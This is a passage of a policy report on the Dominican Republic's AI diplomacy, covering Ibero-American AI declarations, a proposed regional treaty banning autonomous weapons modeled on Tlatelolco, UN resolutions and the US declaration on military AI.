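A month later, on 3 November, Latin American governments joined Spain and Portugal in Madrid to launch an Ibero-American alliance on AI. Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the agreement, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). Both had joined the Santiago and Cartagena declarations, so the Dominican chair cannot assume that every government that supported those declarations will support the next one.

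### What non-binding declarations can do

The best argument for the declarations is that they let governments share the cost of expertise. Few governments in the region can afford their own specialists in AI regulation, disinformation and computing infrastructure. If a small team writes one good method or playbook, 20 governments can use it. A government that would never accept a binding treaty may still adopt a tool that saves it work.

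There is some evidence that voluntary tools spread. *Inteligencia artificial* (Muñoz, 2024) reports that by November 2024, 13 countries and territories in the region, including the Dominican Republic, had used UNESCO's readiness assessment. However, the assessment is easy to adopt because UNESCO helps to carry it out and it does not oblige governments to act afterwards.

Muñoz, the Colombian government's first chief information officer, also makes the main objection. The European Union has a binding AI law with detailed supervision, while Latin American initiatives are mostly declarations. The region lacks specialised bodies to enforce rules and is short of the money and technical skills to assess risky systems. On Muñoz's account, the two regions differ much less in their ethical principles than in their institutions. If that is right, a fifth declaration of principles would add very little,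 and the roadmaps are the part of the process worth judging.

It is unclear how many of the first roadmap's eleven named products were completed. The governments said in Santo Domingo that the roadmap had enabled progress in developing regional instruments, which is vague. Some of the new outputs seem to continue earlier work. The disinformation subgroup of 2024 has become a group of specialists, the guide on gender has become a course, and infrastructure is again the subject of a study. Governments may be building on successful work, or they may have renamed work they did not finish. A short public list of what each country and organisation delivered would settle the question, and the Dominican Republic is now in a position to ask for one.

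The Santo Domingo agreement also has gaps in its content. Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning in Uruguay, welcomed the work on disinformation but told SciDev.Net that the word "sovereignty" is missing. In Montevideo, ministers had called the roadmap an instrument to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty". The omission is odd because the host country's own AI strategy has technological and data sovereignty as an objective. One word matters less than a working data standard, but the host either did not press for it or did not get it. Benotti pointed to another omission, saying that AI was worsening the exploitation of workers and that regional coordination on this was badly needed. The Santiago declaration had made monitoring AI's impact on workers a priority, yet none of the main outputs for 2026–2027 deals with working conditions.

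In a position paper published a month after the summit, Globethics (2026) counted the Santiago, Montevideo and Santo Domingo declarations among the region's strengths, but added that progress on the conditions for benefiting from AI is uneven. Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, said that the most important indicator of success is how many countries turn their commitments into concrete public policies.

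The Dominican Republic passes that test better than most critics of the process might expect, because its ethics code became binding on public bodies in November 2026. But the regional declarations only partly explain this, since the government had promised the code in the ENIA before ministers met in Santiago. The summit probably helped with the timing, because a government about to receive more than 20 delegations has a strong reason to have something to announce, although the decree came after the summit.

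## Autonomous weapons, the United Nations and small island states

The ENIA's boldest diplomatic proposal, objective 1.2.5, is for the Dominican Republic to ban the use of AI as a weapon of war, especially autonomous weapons, and promote a treaty to do the same across Latin America. OGTIC modeled the proposal on the region's treaty against nuclear weapons. The government has since added a ban on autonomous weapons to its ethics code and supported calls for an international treaty. It has also endorsed an American declaration that accepts military AI, including weapons, if armed forces use it responsibly.

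### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Several start from the working definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after activation. For example, a soldier might launch a drone over an area with a description of what to attack. The drone scans the ground with its sensors and strikes when its software finds a match. With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, a person chooses each target.

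Landmines also kill without anyone deciding at that moment. The *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), which the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA) wrote for student debates, does not count them as autonomous weapons because they respond passively and do not pick out targets. The guide reprints part of a 2024 UN report on governments' views, which shows how much they disagree about harder cases. Several governments said that nominal human input is not enough, which would rule out having an officer approve every strike without time to examine it. Several wanted to exempt certain missile-defence systems, which are defensive and follow predictable rules. Another view was that an autonomous weapon need not contain AI.

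The ENIA treats "AI as a weapon of war" and autonomous weapons as nearly the same thing. This is a problem because software that recommends targets to an officer uses AI, but the weapon is not autonomous if the officer really decides. OGTIC does not make clear whether its ban would cover such software. The action plan has one project for the domestic ban and another for the treaty, but none of the strategy's indicators measures progress on either.

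### How far the nuclear comparison works

The Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature in 1967. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have joined it. They may not test, make, acquire or host nuclear weapons, but they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts nuclear material from civilian plants, and a regional agency, OPANAL, oversees the treaty.

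Two protocols extend the treaty to countries outside the region. In one, countries with territories there, such as France and the United Kingdom, accept the same ban for those territories. In the other, the five recognised nuclear powers promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.

OGTIC wrongly says that Latin America is the only continent with a complete treaty banning nuclear weapons. Africa has had one in force since 2009, and the South Pacific, Southeast Asia and Central Asia have their own. But Latin America's was the first for an inhabited region, and it is a good precedent in one respect. Governments agreed to it before any of them had a nuclear weapon, and it is much easier to give up a weapon they do not yet have.

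The Dominican Republic is also a credible sponsor. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Dominican Republic* calls the country an example for other states because it has joined all seven main treaties on weapons of mass destruction and a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker on verification. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and which inspectors can measure. The difference between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software setting, so an army could install different software the day after a drone passed inspection. Records of who approved each strike would help, but few armies would let foreigners read them.

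The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, but it has helped to make biological weapons disreputable. The Soviet Union still violated it for years with a huge secret programme, so governments that want a similar treaty on autonomous weapons should expect some cheating.

Autonomous weapons are also hard to ban because their components have civilian uses. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but few organisations handle enriched uranium. Cameras, processors and image-recognition software are in wide civilian use, and a country that wants to become an AI hub can hardly restrict them. A workable ban would therefore have to cover the finished weapon and how armed forces use it, which are the hardest things for outsiders to check.

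The lack of a definition is probably a smaller obstacle. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, points out that governments negotiating the convention on cluster munitions did not define the weapons until the end.

The most serious weakness of a regional treaty is that it would not bind the countries outside the region that are investing in these weapons. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* names China, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States among them. The treaty would protect Latin Americans from these countries' weapons only if those countries signed something like the nuclear protocols. It also would not directly bind the armed groups in Colombia and Mexico that already use drones. It could still prevent an arms race between neighbours and give the region a common position in wider talks.

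### The ban at home and the call for a treaty

At home, the ban in the November 2026 ethics code presumably covers the armed forces, although the code's title refers to public services. The ban partly fulfils the ENIA's promise of a clear domestic prohibition. But it would not stop a Dominican firm from building such weapons for a foreign customer, and a later president could repeal it. A law passed by Congress could address both problems.

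The diplomacy began before the ENIA. On 23 and 24 February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a regional conference in Belén, near San José, on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons. The resulting Belén Communiqué called for urgent negotiation of a binding international treaty. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* reports that 33 states issued it. The region has 33 independent countries, which suggests that the Dominican Republic was among them. However, Just Security describes the supporters as "nearly every country", so the Dominican Republic's participation is not certain.

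The Dominican position was clear a month later, when Santo Domingo hosted the heads of state and government of Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra on 25 March. The Cumbre Iberoamericana's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023) explicitly echoes the Belén text. The leaders said "meaningful human control" was essential to prevent the further dehumanisation of war and to hold individuals, states and armed groups accountable. They agreed to promote negotiations on a binding international treaty and to work towards common positions.

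This differs from the ENIA's plan in two ways. The leaders wanted an international treaty, while OGTIC proposed one for Latin America. They also wanted "prohibitions and regulations", which would leave some autonomous weapons legal, while OGTIC proposed a blanket ban. The Future of Life Institute describes a treaty that would ban systems that operate without meaningful human control or target people, and limit where and for how long armies could use the rest. The Caribbean Community took a similar approach in September 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, but the Dominican Republic was not a member. OGTIC published its proposal a month later, and it was stricter than what either group of governments had requested.

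In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, on lethal autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The resolution affirms that international law applies to these weapons and asks the secretary-general to collect governments' views, but it contains no ban. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, lists the Dominican Republic as a co-sponsor of what appears to be this resolution. Co-sponsors almost always vote for their own resolutions, so the country very probably voted for it.

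The secretary-general's report followed in July 2024. The United Nations lists the Dominican Republic as a party to two joint replies. One is from all 22 Ibero-American countries and may well repeat the Santo Domingo communiqué. The other is from a more varied group of 14 that includes Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines and the State of Palestine. Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico also sent their own replies, but the report includes none from the Dominican Republic alone. The country seems to offer steady support but prefer to let others lead.

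Progress since then has been slow. Most talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus. Certain states keep blocking negotiations there, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) was still asking governments to approve a negotiating mandate at the convention's review conference in November.

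Speaking more generally, the Dominican delegation also called transparency and confidence-building between states essential at a time of "growing technological challenges" in a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, *Intervention de la Republica Dominicana ante la Primera Comision*. Such measures would be useful for autonomous weapons because governments that cannot inspect each other's software could at least publish their rules for using it.

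### The American declaration

The United States prefers "responsible use" to outright bans. It presented its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, a week before the Belén conference, and released a revised version that November. The State Department's text of the declaration (2023) lists 45 other supporters, none of them from Latin America or the Caribbean. The Dominican Republic had joined by March 2024, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), making it one of the first countries in its region to do so.

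The declaration contains ten measures, none of them legally binding. Among other things, armed forces should check that their AI systems comply with international law, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential ones, train the people who use them, test them throughout their working life and be able to switch them off if they act in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration covers everything from payroll software to weapons. Both worked for the Pentagon, and Steene helped to develop the text.

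Legally, the Dominican Republic can support both the declaration and a ban. The declaration adds no obligations, does not require anyone to acquire autonomous weapons, and does not affect talks in other forums. A narrow ban would also complement the declaration. The army would do without weapons that choose their own targets and follow the American guidelines when it used AI for logistics, surveillance or planning.

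They are much harder to reconcile if the ENIA's call to ban AI as a weapon of war is taken literally. The declaration explicitly preserves states' ability to develop and use military AI, and calls for careful oversight of AI weapons rather than their abolition. Each new supporter also helps Washington argue that voluntary rules are sufficient, the argument the Belén governments were trying to defeat. The Dominican government could avoid much of the contradiction by saying publicly that it sees the declaration as a minimum until there is a treaty.

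### Civilian AI at the United Nations

The main UN decisions on civilian AI provide little information about any single country. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and in July it adopted a China-led resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. The Global Digital Compact followed in September, with plans for an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly later scheduled the Dialogue's first full meeting for July 2026 in Geneva.

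The Assembly adopted all three texts without a vote. The Dominican Republic therefore accepted them, or at least did not block them, but there is no vote count to indicate its level of support. The two resolutions are easy for a developing country to support together, since one offers common standards and the other offers help. Evidence of a distinct Dominican position would have to come from the country's speeches and any amendments it proposed.

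### A small island state or a regional hub?

The Dominican Republic is one of the small island developing states, a group of 39 countries that the UN has recognised since 1992 as sharing particular vulnerabilities. Many are remote, depend on a few industries and can lose a large part of a year's output to one hurricane. The Dominican Republic is far from typical of the group, because it is one of the most populous members, has an upper-middle-income economy and shares its island with Haiti.

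In debates on AI, small island states commonly ask for a real say when governments make the rules, because a delegation of three or four people cannot follow several negotiations at once. They also ask for access to computing power they could never afford alone, training for officials and engineers, and AI that serves their most urgent needs, such as storm forecasts, early warnings and planning for rising seas.

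The ENIA presents the Dominican Republic mostly as a regional hub. Its "Diplomacy 4.0" programme aims to make the country a significant player in AI, with a special course for diplomats and an agreement between OGTIC and the foreign ministry. The section on intellectual property comes closest to the small islands' demand for a voice, but the government goes further there and says it wants a leading role in global governance, independent of the "great centres of power".

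The Dominican Republic shares some practical interests with small island states. The ENIA proposes regional repositories of climate and health data, and databases on natural disasters for training AI systems, which would be as useful to Barbados as to the Dominican Republic. But most of this evidence dates from 2023, and Dominican diplomats may well present the country differently at the UN in New York or Geneva.

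The choice matters most for computing power. Small islands usually want cheap or shared access, while the ENIA's Data Hub was supposed to sell capacity to the country's neighbours. If the government acquired the computers it needs, it could combine the two by hosting a shared facility with time reserved for smaller islands. That would give other Caribbean states a reason to support its ambitions.
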